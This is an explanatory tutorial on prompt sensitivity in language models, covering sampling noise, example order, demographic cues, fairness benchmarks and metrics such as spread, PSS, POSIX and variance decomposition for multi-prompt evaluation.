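# Prompt Sensitivity in Language Models: Language, Example Order and Demographic Cues

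## What a prompt contains, and which parts should not matter

A language model is a program that continues text. Its prompt is everything it receives before it answers: instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the question, and whatever the application adds about the user. Prompt sensitivity is how much the model's output changes when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter for the task. For example, the answer may change when someone translates the question into Spanish, swaps two of the examples, or signs with a different name. Sometimes the difference is an error, sometimes it is reasonable, and sometimes the model would have answered differently even if the prompt had stayed the same.

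### How a model arrives at an answer

Models work on tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token. The software appends that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

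The decoder can simply take the most probable token each time, which engineers call greedy decoding. Or it can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If z_i is the raw score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the front-runner, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support system with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

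| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, more than a third of runs start with something other than the most likely opening. Each chosen token becomes part of the text that determines the next one, so a run that opens by escalating the case will probably end quite differently from one that opens by looking up the order.

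Even with greedy decoding, real servers often give different answers to the same prompt. (Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero in the formula, so most software treats it as a request for greedy decoding.) *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

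The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so a long sum can come out slightly different depending on the order of the additions. That order depends on how many other requests the server is handling in the same batch, which users cannot observe or control. If two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit is enough to reverse their ranking. When the engineers switched to routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

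This noise is largest where the model is uncertain about the next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it in token probabilities across several models and types of chip, and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and substantial for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. One would also expect a small rewording to change the answer where the model is uncertain, so the two effects are easy to confuse.

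Outside researchers cannot even try to turn off sampling in some of the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for temperature and for reading token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra always reasons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out. Researchers can still estimate the run-to-run noise, as any study of prompt sensitivity must, by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the answer changes. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) builds in this estimate by including an "identity" condition, which returns the problem unchanged, alongside paraphrases and other rewrites. If paraphrasing changes 8% of answers and resending the identical prompt changes 7%, paraphrasing has very little effect beyond the noise.

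### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can show the model a task as well as describe it. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a three-line prompt about film reviews. The first line labels the review "Subpar acting." as Negative, and the second labels "Beautiful film." as Positive. The third gives the review "Amazing." and stops where the label should be. The model completes the third line with whichever of the two labels has the higher probability.

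Researchers call this in-context learning, and the worked lines are in-context examples, or demonstrations. "Learning" is a slightly loose term, because the model's parameters don't change. The examples are only text for the model to continue, and they have no effect once the prompt is gone. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of examples, while a many-shot prompt contains dozens to thousands.

Zhao and colleagues divide such a prompt into a format, a set of examples, and an order for those examples. Anyone writing the film-review prompt has to put one example first, but there seems to be no reason to prefer either. A person would learn the same thing from the two labelled reviews in either order.

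However, the order of the examples does change the model's computation. In the usual design, the calculation at each position in the text can use earlier positions but not later ones. The model's internal representation of "Beautiful film." can therefore incorporate "Subpar acting." only if "Subpar acting." comes first. Swapping the lines also changes which example is next to the gap. These differences can shift the final probabilities, but one has to measure whether they shift far enough to change the answer. In one version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, reordering four film-review examples could move accuracy from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 93%. Trying every order is impractical for longer prompts, because the number of possible orders rises from 24 with four examples to 40,320 with eight.

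### What it means for an answer to stay the same

That version of GPT-3 lacks a property formally called invariance. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a model f as invariant under an input transformation g if f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x. Let x be a prompt for a task with one right answer, and let x′ be a meaning-preserving variant, a rewritten prompt that asks for the same thing. Then f(x) should equal f(x′).

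With sampling, a model's answer to the same prompt can vary between runs. If f(x) is the output of a single run, an invariant model will sometimes fail the test and a very unstable one will sometimes pass. It is better to define f(x) as the model's most frequent answer over many runs or, more strictly, as the whole distribution of its answers.

Invariance does not guarantee accuracy. A model that labeled every film review "Positive" would be perfectly invariant but useless. Pres and colleagues want developers to train models directly for consistency, and they pair that objective with one for accuracy to rule out such trivial solutions.

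*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which concerns models that grade other models' work, uses formal semantics to argue for expecting invariance. On this view, a rational system should produce equivalent outputs for two expressions that are true under exactly the same conditions. This is a reasonable starting point, but most prompts are questions or instructions, which aren't true or false in the way statements are. Whether two instructions are equivalent is often a judgement call.

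It is easy to misjudge which parts of a prompt should not matter. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported the second, contradicted it, or left the matter open. They kept the pairs fixed and varied only the instruction, with one version drawing attention to support, another to contradiction, and another to missing information. They expected each version to shift the labels in its own direction, and they found measurable changes in the models' judgements. It would be odd to count such changes as a fault, since the models had been instructed to look for different things. Every claim of prompt sensitivity depends on x′ asking the same question as x, and that needs to be checked too.

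### Language, order and hints about the user

Three kinds of surface change recur in this research, and each includes cases where the right answer should clearly stay the same.

When a user asks a question in a different language, the text of the answer should change to match. For example, a model asked for the capital of Austria should answer "Vienna" in English and "Wien" in German. Pres and colleagues use the term equivariance for this pattern, in which a change to the input should produce a matching change in the output. Invariance across languages means that the content of the answer stays the same apart from translation.

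The film-review prompt covers example order. "Amazing." is a positive review whether the negative example comes first or second.

The third kind is the demographic cue, meaning anything in the prompt that suggests which group a person belongs to. For example, suppose one user asks whether 91 is prime, and another asks the same thing after mentioning that she is a grandmother. The model should tell both that it isn't, since 91 is 7 times 13. The grandmother's cue is explicit, but cues can also be implicit, as when a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation hints at a person's background.

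### When the answer ought to change

Deciding which parts of a prompt should not matter is harder outside arithmetic, because the right answer can depend on who is asking. The legal age to buy beer is 21 in the United States and 16 in Germany, so a model that gave users in both countries the same number would be consistent but wrong for one of them. Similarly, when a user reports sudden pain in the lower abdomen, a good answer has to consider a complication of pregnancy if the user is a woman of 25, but should consider other causes if the user is a man of 70.

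Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, criticize much of the research on bias in language models on this point. One of their test questions, based on US employment law, describes a clothing shop that bans headwear for staff and asks which item the shop could refuse to let an interviewee wear: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The answer is the cap, because employers must make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. A model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong. Yet of the 37 existing fairness benchmarks for language models that Wang and colleagues reviewed, they judged that 32 were based on the ideal of treating groups identically. Such a benchmark counts any difference in treatment between groups as a fault, including differences that a lawyer or a doctor would consider necessary.

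We can test any change in a prompt by asking whether the changed feature carries information that a correct answer should use. The patient's age and sex carry a good deal of it, but nothing in the grandmother's remark bears on 91. The order of two film reviews also carries no such information, though order could matter in a list of examples arranged from oldest to newest to show a trend.

Language is harder to classify because it is weak evidence of where the user lives. Someone who asks in German about a beer law is more likely to live in Germany, but may live in Vienna, Zurich or Texas. A sensible reply would give the German rule and say that it assumes Germany.

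Whether a part of the prompt should affect the answer depends on more than whether it is informative. A first name carries statistical information about a person's sex, ethnicity and religion, which a model could use to guess many other things, but that does not mean a model screening job applications may use it. Wang and colleagues allow for this in each of their eight question sets by including 1,000 questions that call for distinguishing between groups and 1,000 that call for treating them alike. A model cannot do well on both halves by always differentiating or by never doing so.

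Some evidence suggests that models do better when they take the test's two steps separately. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models often fall back on equal treatment because it is easier than working out which differences matter. Its method has the model first identify the group differences relevant to the situation, then decide. This beat one-step prompting across four benchmarks and ten models. The result fits the proposed explanation, but splitting a hard question in two might also help for other reasons.

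For some questions, the test cannbe applied until someone supplies a standard. If a model asked whether a country should raise its retirement age leans towards yes in French and no in Japanese, neither reply can be called a mistake, because there is no correct answer. Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive questions, which have a reasonably objective answer, from normative ones, where whoever writes the test must say which values it assumes. A developer who wants the model to hold one position everywhere will see a defect in the French and Japanese replies, but one who wants it to reflect local opinion may not.

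### Why one prompt is not enough

Prompt sensitivity affects benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. Running a benchmark requires writing an instruction, choosing a layout, picking and ordering some examples, and settling on a language. A different reasonable choice at any of these steps might have produced a different score. The published score is therefore one draw from the distribution of scores that the same model would get across all the prompts a competent person might have written.

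Repeating the test does not solve this by itself. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that much routine evaluation assumes the prompt and decoding settings determine the output, but on real servers the output can vary even when neither changes. Averaging over many runs deals with that variation, but even a thousand runs of one wording don't show how the model would do on another. If one model scores anywhere from 71 to 79 depending on the phrasing and another always scores between 74 and 76, a single prompt could put either of them ahead, and a league table with one number per model would not show this.

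Studies of demographic cues face a further difficulty, because adding a cue also adds words. If answers shift after a user writes "I am a grandmother", the cause might be the demographic information or the extra sentence. A careful experiment includes a comparison prompt with a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place.

The general remedy is multi-prompt evaluation, which tests the model on many variants of each prompt and reports the distribution of scores along with the average. But running ten wordings five times each takes fifty times as many requests as a single pass through the benchmark.

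## Measures of prompt sensitivity

Suppose a researcher puts four questions to a model under three wordings of the same instruction, and marks each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Prompt B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Prompt C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |

A model can get the same benchmark score with prompts A, B and C, yet answer a particular question wrong with A and right with B and C. Whether the model counts as sensitive depends on the measure, and researchers use at least half a dozen.

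### Spread and standard deviation

Write Y_ij for the mark that prompt i earns on question j, and S_i for prompt i's average mark over all the questions. The simplest measure is the spread, which Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2023 for prompt formats:

spread = max_i S_i − min_i S_i

The spread is easy to interpret, since it shows how much an unlucky choice of wording can cost. In the example it is 0.

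One drawback of the spread is that it grows with the number of wordings tested, because each extra wording can set a new highest or lowest score. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the spread averages about 4.7 points for five wordings and about 10 for a hundred. Published spreads are therefore comparable only if the researchers tested similar numbers of wordings.

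The standard deviation across I wordings largely avoids this problem:

s = √( Σ_i (S_i − S̄)² / (I − 1) )

Here S̄ is the average of the S_i. Testing more wordings makes s more precise without systematically making it larger. s can also be used to judge a single published score. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues measured how many standard deviations a benchmark's original prompt scored from the average over all prompts. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the original prompt scored more than one standard deviation above the average in 35 of 57 subjects, so the usual single-prompt test would have overstated the model's typical performance in those subjects.

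In the example, s is also 0 because both measures start from whole-benchmark averages, in which changes on individual questions can cancel out. A similar effect appeared in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which tested 15 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 100 prompt templates. Averaged over all subjects, the spreads were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, most models had an average spread of around 10 points.

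### Agreement on individual questions

Comparing prompts question by question avoids this cancellation. Pairwise agreement is the share of questions on which two prompts both lead to a correct answer or both lead to an incorrect one. Prompts A and B agree on questions 1 and 4 and disagree on the other two, so their agreement is 50%. Agreement is also 50% for A and C, and for B and C.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, turned this into a score called PromptSensiScore, or PSS. For each question, one takes the absolute difference in marks for every pair of prompts and averages over the pairs. PSS is the mean of those averages over all questions:

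PSS = (1/J) Σ_j [ Σ_{i<k} |Y_ij − Y_kj| / (I(I − 1)/2) ]

On questions 1, 2 and 3, two of the three pairs disagree, so each question scores 2/3. Question 4 scores 0, and averaging the four gives a PSS of 0.5. With right-or-wrong marking, PSS is one minus the average pairwise agreement. The formula also works for open-ended answers, such as essays, if a grader gives marks between 0 and 1, but the grader is often another language model with its own prompt sensitivity.

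Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a PSS below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness. At that level, swapping one wording for another, chosen at random, changes whether the answer is right on fewer than one question in ten. When answers are marked only right or wrong, the PSS cannot reach 1 with more than two prompts. Disagreement is greatest when half the prompts produce right answers and half produce wrong ones, so the maximum PSS with the 12 prompts that Zhuo and colleagues used is about 0.55.

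Agreement also depends on accuracy. Two prompts that are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will agree on about 90% of questions. At 75% accuracy, they will agree on only 62.5%. A strong model therefore tends to get a good PSS just because it makes few mistakes, while a model that gets every question wrong gets a perfect PSS.

It helps to look separately at the questions a model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. Habba and colleagues sorted questions by the share of variants a model answered correctly, and found some that it always got right and some that it always got wrong. The always-wrong questions add nothing to PSS, but few users would call the model reliable on them.

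### Measures based on the answers themselves

Marking answers only as right or wrong hides changes from one wrong answer to another. Suppose the correct option is A, and a model picks B under one wording, C under another and D under a third. Its correctness never changes, so its PSS is 0, the same as for a model that picks B every time. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of accuracy-based measures in general.

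Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed a sensitivity score for classification tasks that needs no marking at all. One asks the model to classify an input x under Q rephrasings of the instruction, and averages the probabilities it gives to each of the C possible classes. If p̄(y) is the average probability of class y, then

sensitivity(x) = − Σ_y p̄(y) ln p̄(y) / ln C

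The numerator is the entropy of the averaged distribution, a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are. Dividing by ln C puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. For a task with six classes and 30 rephrasings, sensitivity is 0 if all 30 give the same class. If 15 give "person" and 15 give "place", it is ln 2 / ln 6, or about 0.39.

The score doesn't require right answers, so a developer can compute it on unlabelled customer emails. But it can mislead when the model itself is uncertain. If the model gives "person" and "place" a probability of one half each under every rephrasing, the formula again returns 0.39, even though rewording changes nothing. Errica and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which largely avoids the problem. A more general fix is to compute the entropy under each wording separately and subtract the average from the total entropy, which leaves only the part that comes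 from the wording.

Their companion score, consistency, compares two inputs x and x′ that belong to the same class:

consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_y |p̄(y | x) − p̄(y | x′)|

Suppose a model classifies two questions about a person under different rephrasings of the prompt. If it puts one in the right class 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time, and its only other answer is "entity", consistency is 0.6. The score is meant to help with debugging. When a model is sensitive but consistent, rewording the prompt causes similar mistakes across the whole class, so the prompt probably needs work. The fault may lie with the model if it is both sensitive and inconsistent.

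Consistency requires labeled data, and it is hard to interpret when sensitivity is near zero. On a set of scientific abstracts, Llama 3 had a sensitivity of only 0.04 but a consistency of 0.48. Its predictions hardly changed when the instruction changed. Consistency was low because the model put many abstracts in the wrong class, which is also reflected in its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.63.

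POSIX, the index from Chatterjee and colleagues, goes beneath the answers to their probabilities. Let x_1 to x_N be prompts that ask for the same thing, y_j the model's response to x_j, and L_j the length of that response in tokens. The index for this set of prompts is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) |log( P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j) )|

Each term measures how much the probability of a response changes when another wording replaces the one that produced it. Averaging ψ over all the questions gives the POSIX score. Suppose a model answers "Vienna" to two versions of a question, with a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other. If "Vienna" is a single token, ψ is ln 3, or about 1.1. Every measure based on the final answer would be 0, even though "Vienna" is much less likely under the second version and another small change in wording might produce a different answer.

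POSIX values have no upper limit, but they can be converted back into probability ratios. The 2023 model Llama-2-7B scored 1.12 on MMLU when Chatterjee and colleagues changed the template and 0.08 when they added spelling mistakes. These scores mean that the probability per token typically changed by a factor of about 3 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

The index also rises when two responses mean the same thing in different words, since "It's Vienna" may be an unlikely continuation of a prompt that elicited a full sentence. It requires a lot of computation as well. With the 21 prompts per question that Chatterjee and colleagues used, the formula requires 420 comparisons for each question.

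The biggest obstacle to measuring prompt sensitivity is now access to token probabilities. POSIX requires them, but OpenAI's newest models do not return them when they reason before answering. Even on an open model, reasoning complicates the calculation, because the probability of a final answer is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to it. For current frontier models, researchers mostly have to measure sensitivity by counting answers instead.

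### Changes in ranking

People often consult a benchmark to choose between models, and for them the important question is whether a different prompt would change the order. One can count the share of prompts that give a different order from the usual one. Kendall's W summarises the agreement among many rankings in one number. If m prompts each rank n models, and D is the sum of squared differences between the models' rank totals and the average total, then

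W = 12D / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when every prompt ranks the models in the same order and 0 when the models' rank totals are all equal. When only two models are compared and one beats the other under two prompts out of three, W is only 0.11.

The same model can look stable or unstable on this measure depending on its competitors. In the MMLU tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. But when Maia Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade four models of similar ability using 100 versions of the grading instructions, the order changed in 36% of the versions. In *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of repeated testing, an index of ranking instability ranged from 10% to 42% across pairs of models on one set of science questions.

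A ranking also doesn't show how much the scores changed. A wording that lowers every model's score by 10 points leaves the ranking the same, while a swap between models at 75.1% and 75.0% counts as much as a swap between models far apart. A swap may also have a cause other than the wording, since *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the order of models can change when the tester switches from greedy decoding to sampling.

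### Splitting the variance

The example shows both equal scores and frequent disagreement. An analysis of variance puts the two on one scale by splitting the variation in the twelve marks into parts due to the prompts, the questions, and particular combinations of prompt and question.

The average mark is 0.75. Nine marks of 1 lie 0.25 above it and three marks of 0 lie 0.75 below, so the total sum of squares is 9 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.5625 = 2.25. All three prompts average 0.75, so the prompt part is 0. The first three questions average 2/3 and the last averages 1, which makes the question part 3 × [3 × (2/3 − 3/4)² + (1 − 3/4)²] = 0.25. The remainder is the interaction:

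| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0 | 0% |
| Question | 0.25 | 11% |
| Prompt-question interaction | 2.00 | 89% |
| Total | 2.25 | 100% |

When prompt and question interact, each prompt is better on some questions but none is better overall. The spread measures only overall differences between prompts, while PSS and pairwise agreement also reflect the interaction.

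With one run per cell, however, the 2.00 labelled "interaction" could include noise or be nothing but noise. Prompt A may always fail on question 3, or the model may answer questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly two times out of three whatever the prompt, with the zeros falling where they did by chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that applies the same analysis to models and test questions, explains that separating interaction from noise requires repeated trials.

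Suppose the researcher runs every cell R times. The variation among runs within a cell can only be noise. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square, and the variance due to genuine interaction is then

σ²_interaction = (MS_interaction − MS_within) / R

Suppose R = 10 and the mark in each cell is the same all ten times. The interaction sum of squares is 20 with (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom, so its mean square is 3.33. The mean square within cells is 0. Dividing the difference between the two mean squares by R gives an estimate of 0.33, so the interaction is real. If the model instead has a two-in-three chance of being right on each of the first three questions under every prompt, both mean squares should be near 0.17. Their difference is then close to 0, and the apparent interaction was noise.

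This control has a simpler version for pairwise disagreement. Let p and q be the probabilities of a right answer to one question under two wordings. Single runs of the two wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first wording and 2q(1 − q) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two same-wording probabilities from the probability for different wordings leaves (p − q)².

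For example, let p be 0.9 and q be 0.6. The two wordings disagree in 42% of trials. But repeating the same wording produces disagreement in 33% of trials on average, so the rewording adds only 9 percentage points. Disagreement rates published without a repeat condition can therefore be mostly noise.

### How large the interaction is in practice

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) measured the interaction in four small open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was fine-tuned in several ways, and the results average over these methods. The tests covered 11 datasets, with 5 to 15 human-written templates for each.

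Sadrieh's calculation compares two gaps. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst template on a single example, averaged over examples. The global gap is the difference between the best and worst template on the whole dataset, which is the ordinary spread. The interaction fraction is

1 − global gap / local gap

If one template were best on every example and another were always worst, the two gaps would be equal and the fraction would be 0. The average was 54%, so comparing only the best and worst overall scores misses more than half of the variability on individual examples. The fraction was above 70% on ANLI, which tests whether one text supports another, and on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, was the exception at 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every example.

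This 54% and the 89% in the worked example are calculated differently. In that example, the global gap is 0 and the local gap is 0.75, so Sadrieh's fraction would be 100%. The sum-of-squares share is lower because its total includes differences in difficulty between questions.

Guessing can also produce a high interaction fraction. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would have a fraction of about 94% with two prompts and 400 questions, because random differences between the prompts remain on individual questions but cancel in the average. Sadrieh used greedy decoding, which removes random sampling, but irrelevant details of the wording can still change the answers of a model that is close to guessing. This may explain some of the highest figures, such as 93% for the smallest model on WiC.

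The fraction fell with model size, from 57% to 53% between the two Llama models and from 66% to 41% between the two Qwen models, so it would be risky to assume that 54% holds for a frontier model. Sadrieh's main recommendation is to report the variance across wordings for each example and then average it, as well as comparing whole-dataset scores. This seems right whatever the exact fraction.

Sadrieh also reports this variance for "solvable" examples only, meaning those the model gets right under at least one template. This stops a model from appearing robust by failing every time. The filter is loose, however, because with 15 templates and four answer options, a model that guessed independently each time would "solve" 99% of the examples.

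### Estimating scores without running every combination

Running every prompt with every question is expensive. Habba and colleagues built more than 6,500 variants of each base question, and creating the dataset took about 5,000 hours of GPU time, even though no model had more than 8 billion parameters. They estimate that the same computing time would cost over $25,000 in the cloud.

PromptEval, the method from Maia Polo and colleagues, fills in most of such a grid by statistical prediction. It borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different questions. Each prompt i gets a number θ_i for how well it works, and each question j gets a number β_j for how hard it is. The probability of a right answer is

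P(Y_ij = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

The tester runs a small sample of cells, chosen so that every prompt and every question comes up about equally often, and fits the θs and βs to the results. Each prompt's estimated score combines the actual results for the tested cells with predicted probabilities for the rest. Sorting the estimated scores gives the whole distribution. Its median represents typical performance, while the 5th percentile might represent a user with no skill at writing prompts and the 95th an expert.

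Prediction helps because a sparse sample alone gives only a rough score for each prompt. If a tester spreads 200 runs evenly over 100 prompts, each prompt gets two questions, and its raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The fitted model corrects for how hard those two questions were. Some versions of PromptEval also use features of the prompts, such as line breaks and colons, so that results from one prompt help estimate the scores of similar prompts.

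In tests on three benchmarks with complete grids, 200 runs, or about 1% of all cells, were enough to estimate the median accurately, but estimating the extremes took more. According to Maia Polo and colleagues, a good estimate takes two to four times as much computation as an ordinary single-prompt test, while running all 100 templates in full takes a hundred times as much.

However, the formula has no term for the interaction, so it assumes that a better prompt is better on every question. Fitted to the three prompts in the worked example, it would give them equal values of θ and a correct spread of 0. It would also predict the same chance of success under all three prompts on any given question, and its output would not show the disagreement on half the questions. PromptEval estimates the distribution of benchmark scores, so it cannot replace PSS or Sadrieh's local variance.

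PSS averages disagreement over pairs of prompts, so a tester can estimate it directly by drawing two wordings at random for each question and running only those. A third run repeats one of the two, chosen at random, to measure disagreement due to noise. With enough questions, these three passes through the benchmark give unbiased estimates of both PSS and the noise, although they give little information about any particular wording.

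### How many wordings and repeats a test needs

The number of prompt wordings needed varies from test to test, and *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding it by experiment. The tester first chooses an acceptable error, for which the paper suggests one percentage point with 90% confidence. A cheap reference model then answers the benchmark under 100 random sets of wordings, and its average score across all 100 is treated as the true score. The tester draws smaller subsets from the 100 to find how many sets are needed for the average to fall reliably within the chosen margin of that score.

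The answer varied with both the model and the benchmark. But a small Llama model gave a safe upper limit for one almost nine times its size, so the calibration doesn't have to be run on the larger model. Lior and colleagues apply the same margin of 0.01 to the variance, but this requirement is much weaker than it looks. Scores with a standard deviation of 5 points have a variance of only 0.0025, so even an estimate of zero would fall within the margin.

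The standard formula for the error of an average gives a rough estimate of how many wordings a test needs. To estimate the mean score within ε points with 90% confidence, a test needs about (1.645 s / ε)² wordings, where s is the standard deviation of scores across wordings. For a margin of one point, that is 3 wordings if s is 1 point, 25 if it is 3, and 68 if it is 5. Errica and colleagues settled on 30 rephrasings, near the middle of this range, after finding that more made little difference.

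Repeats do a different job. If a test uses I wordings, J questions and R runs of each combination, the variance of its overall average is

σ²_prompt / I + σ²_question / J + σ²_interaction / (I J) + σ²_noise / (I J R)

Extra runs reduce only the last term. Twenty wordings run once each therefore estimate the average better than five wordings run four times each, with the same total number of runs. But a test with no repeats cannot separate noise from interaction, so a sensible compromise is to use many wordings and repeat a random subset of the cells.

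More questions may help more than either. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for a single wording. With n questions and k runs of each, the variance of the score is

(μ − μ² − σ²) / (n k) + σ² / n

where μ is the average chance of a right answer and σ² is how much that chance varies between questions. Suppose μ is 0.75 and σ is 0.3. With 200 questions and one run each, the standard error is 3.1 points. Ten runs of each question bring it down to 2.2, and no number of runs can bring it below 2.1. Going to 800 questions with a single run each brings it down to 1.5, for less than half the cost of the ten runs.

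Repeated runs matter more when the aim is to classify the model's behaviour on each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether the 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests, using 20 runs per request with different random seeds and temperatures. A single run matched the majority verdict of the 20 in 92.5% of cases, and three runs raised that to 95%. *Stochastic CHAOS* recommends 4, 8 or 16 samples per item. Three runs are probably a minimum, and are too few to estimate the noise on any one question precisely.

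Finding the best wording is harder than estimating the average score, because the top prompt in a small trial often scores highest by chance. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top prompt frequently changed when the evaluation conditions did, especially with small evaluation budgets. It proposes ranking prompts by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated score minus an allowance for uncertainty. A prompt with a slightly lower average score can then rank first if its score is less uncertain.

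All these calculations assume that the wordings are a fair sample of what people might write. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of basic reliability, has 315 families of five prompts, each an original question and four variants. It tried each candidate variant four times on each of seven models and kept the variant only if at least one of the 28 attempts failed. This is a reasonable way to find weak points, but it can exaggerate how often ordinary rewording causes errors. Even if each attempt had only a 2% chance of failing at random, a variant would have a 43% chance of at least one failure. Some variants also change the correct answer, for instance by altering a detail in the question, so researchers can compare accuracy within a family but not whether the answers match.

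## Wording and formatting: how large the effect is and how much comes from scoring

The best-known figure for prompt sensitivity is a gap of 76 percentage points between two layouts of the same task. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reported it for LLaMA-2-13B, a mid-sized open model of that year. It was the largest gap across more than 50 tasks, and the median was 7.5 points. Later studies of wording and formatting have also found a few very large gaps and many modest ones. Part of the difference comes from how researchers score the answers.

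### Searching for the best and worst format

Sclar and colleagues built a tool called FormatSpread to find such gaps. It uses a small grammar to generate variants of a template such as "Passage: … || Answer: …". The variants can differ in the capitalization of "Passage", the punctuation after it, the spacing between the two fields, and the style of any option labels, such as (A) or [A]. The words stay the same, so there is little doubt that the variants ask for the same thing.

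Testing every format on every question would cost too much. FormatSpread therefore treats the search like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. Each format is a machine, and its payout is its accuracy on the full dataset. The tool represents what it has learned about each format as a probability distribution over possible accuracies:

accuracy of format i ~ Beta(α_i + right answers so far, β_i + wrong answers so far)

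Here α_i and β_i encode the starting guess. In each round the tool draws one random accuracy from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's counts. Formats that have done badly rarely produce the highest draw, so they use little of the budget. The tool spends half the budget finding the best format and the other half finding the worst, using the lowest draw in each round.

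The median of 7.5 points comes from 53 tasks, each tested with ten random formats. Sclar and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with 320 formats and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other model led by at least two points under another format 14% of the time.

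In 2024 Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with 6.5 million instances in all. They found that paraphrasing an instruction could change both the models' scores and their ranking.

### Larger grids and a single character

The DOVE dataset from Habba and colleagues varies five features of a multiple-choice prompt together: 6 styles of option label, 7 separators between options, 6 option orders, 13 phrasings of the instruction, and either zero or five worked examples. It contains about 250 million model outputs.

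OLMo, a small model, scored from 1% to 99% on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, depending on the prompt. The order of the options may explain much of this range, because one of the six orders always puts the correct answer first. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% with that order and 0% with any order that always put the correct answer elsewhere. This would be a serious bias, but it has little to do with wording. When Habba and colleagues averaged over all the other features, changing the phrasing moved Mistral-7B's accuracy by 8 points, close to the typical spread that Sclar and colleagues found for layout.

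Adding five worked examples generally narrowed the range of scores, but the choice of separator between the examples also affects scores. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator and changed nothing else. On MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, scores varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive. On a test of common-sense questions, scores varied by 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29 for the 8B version.

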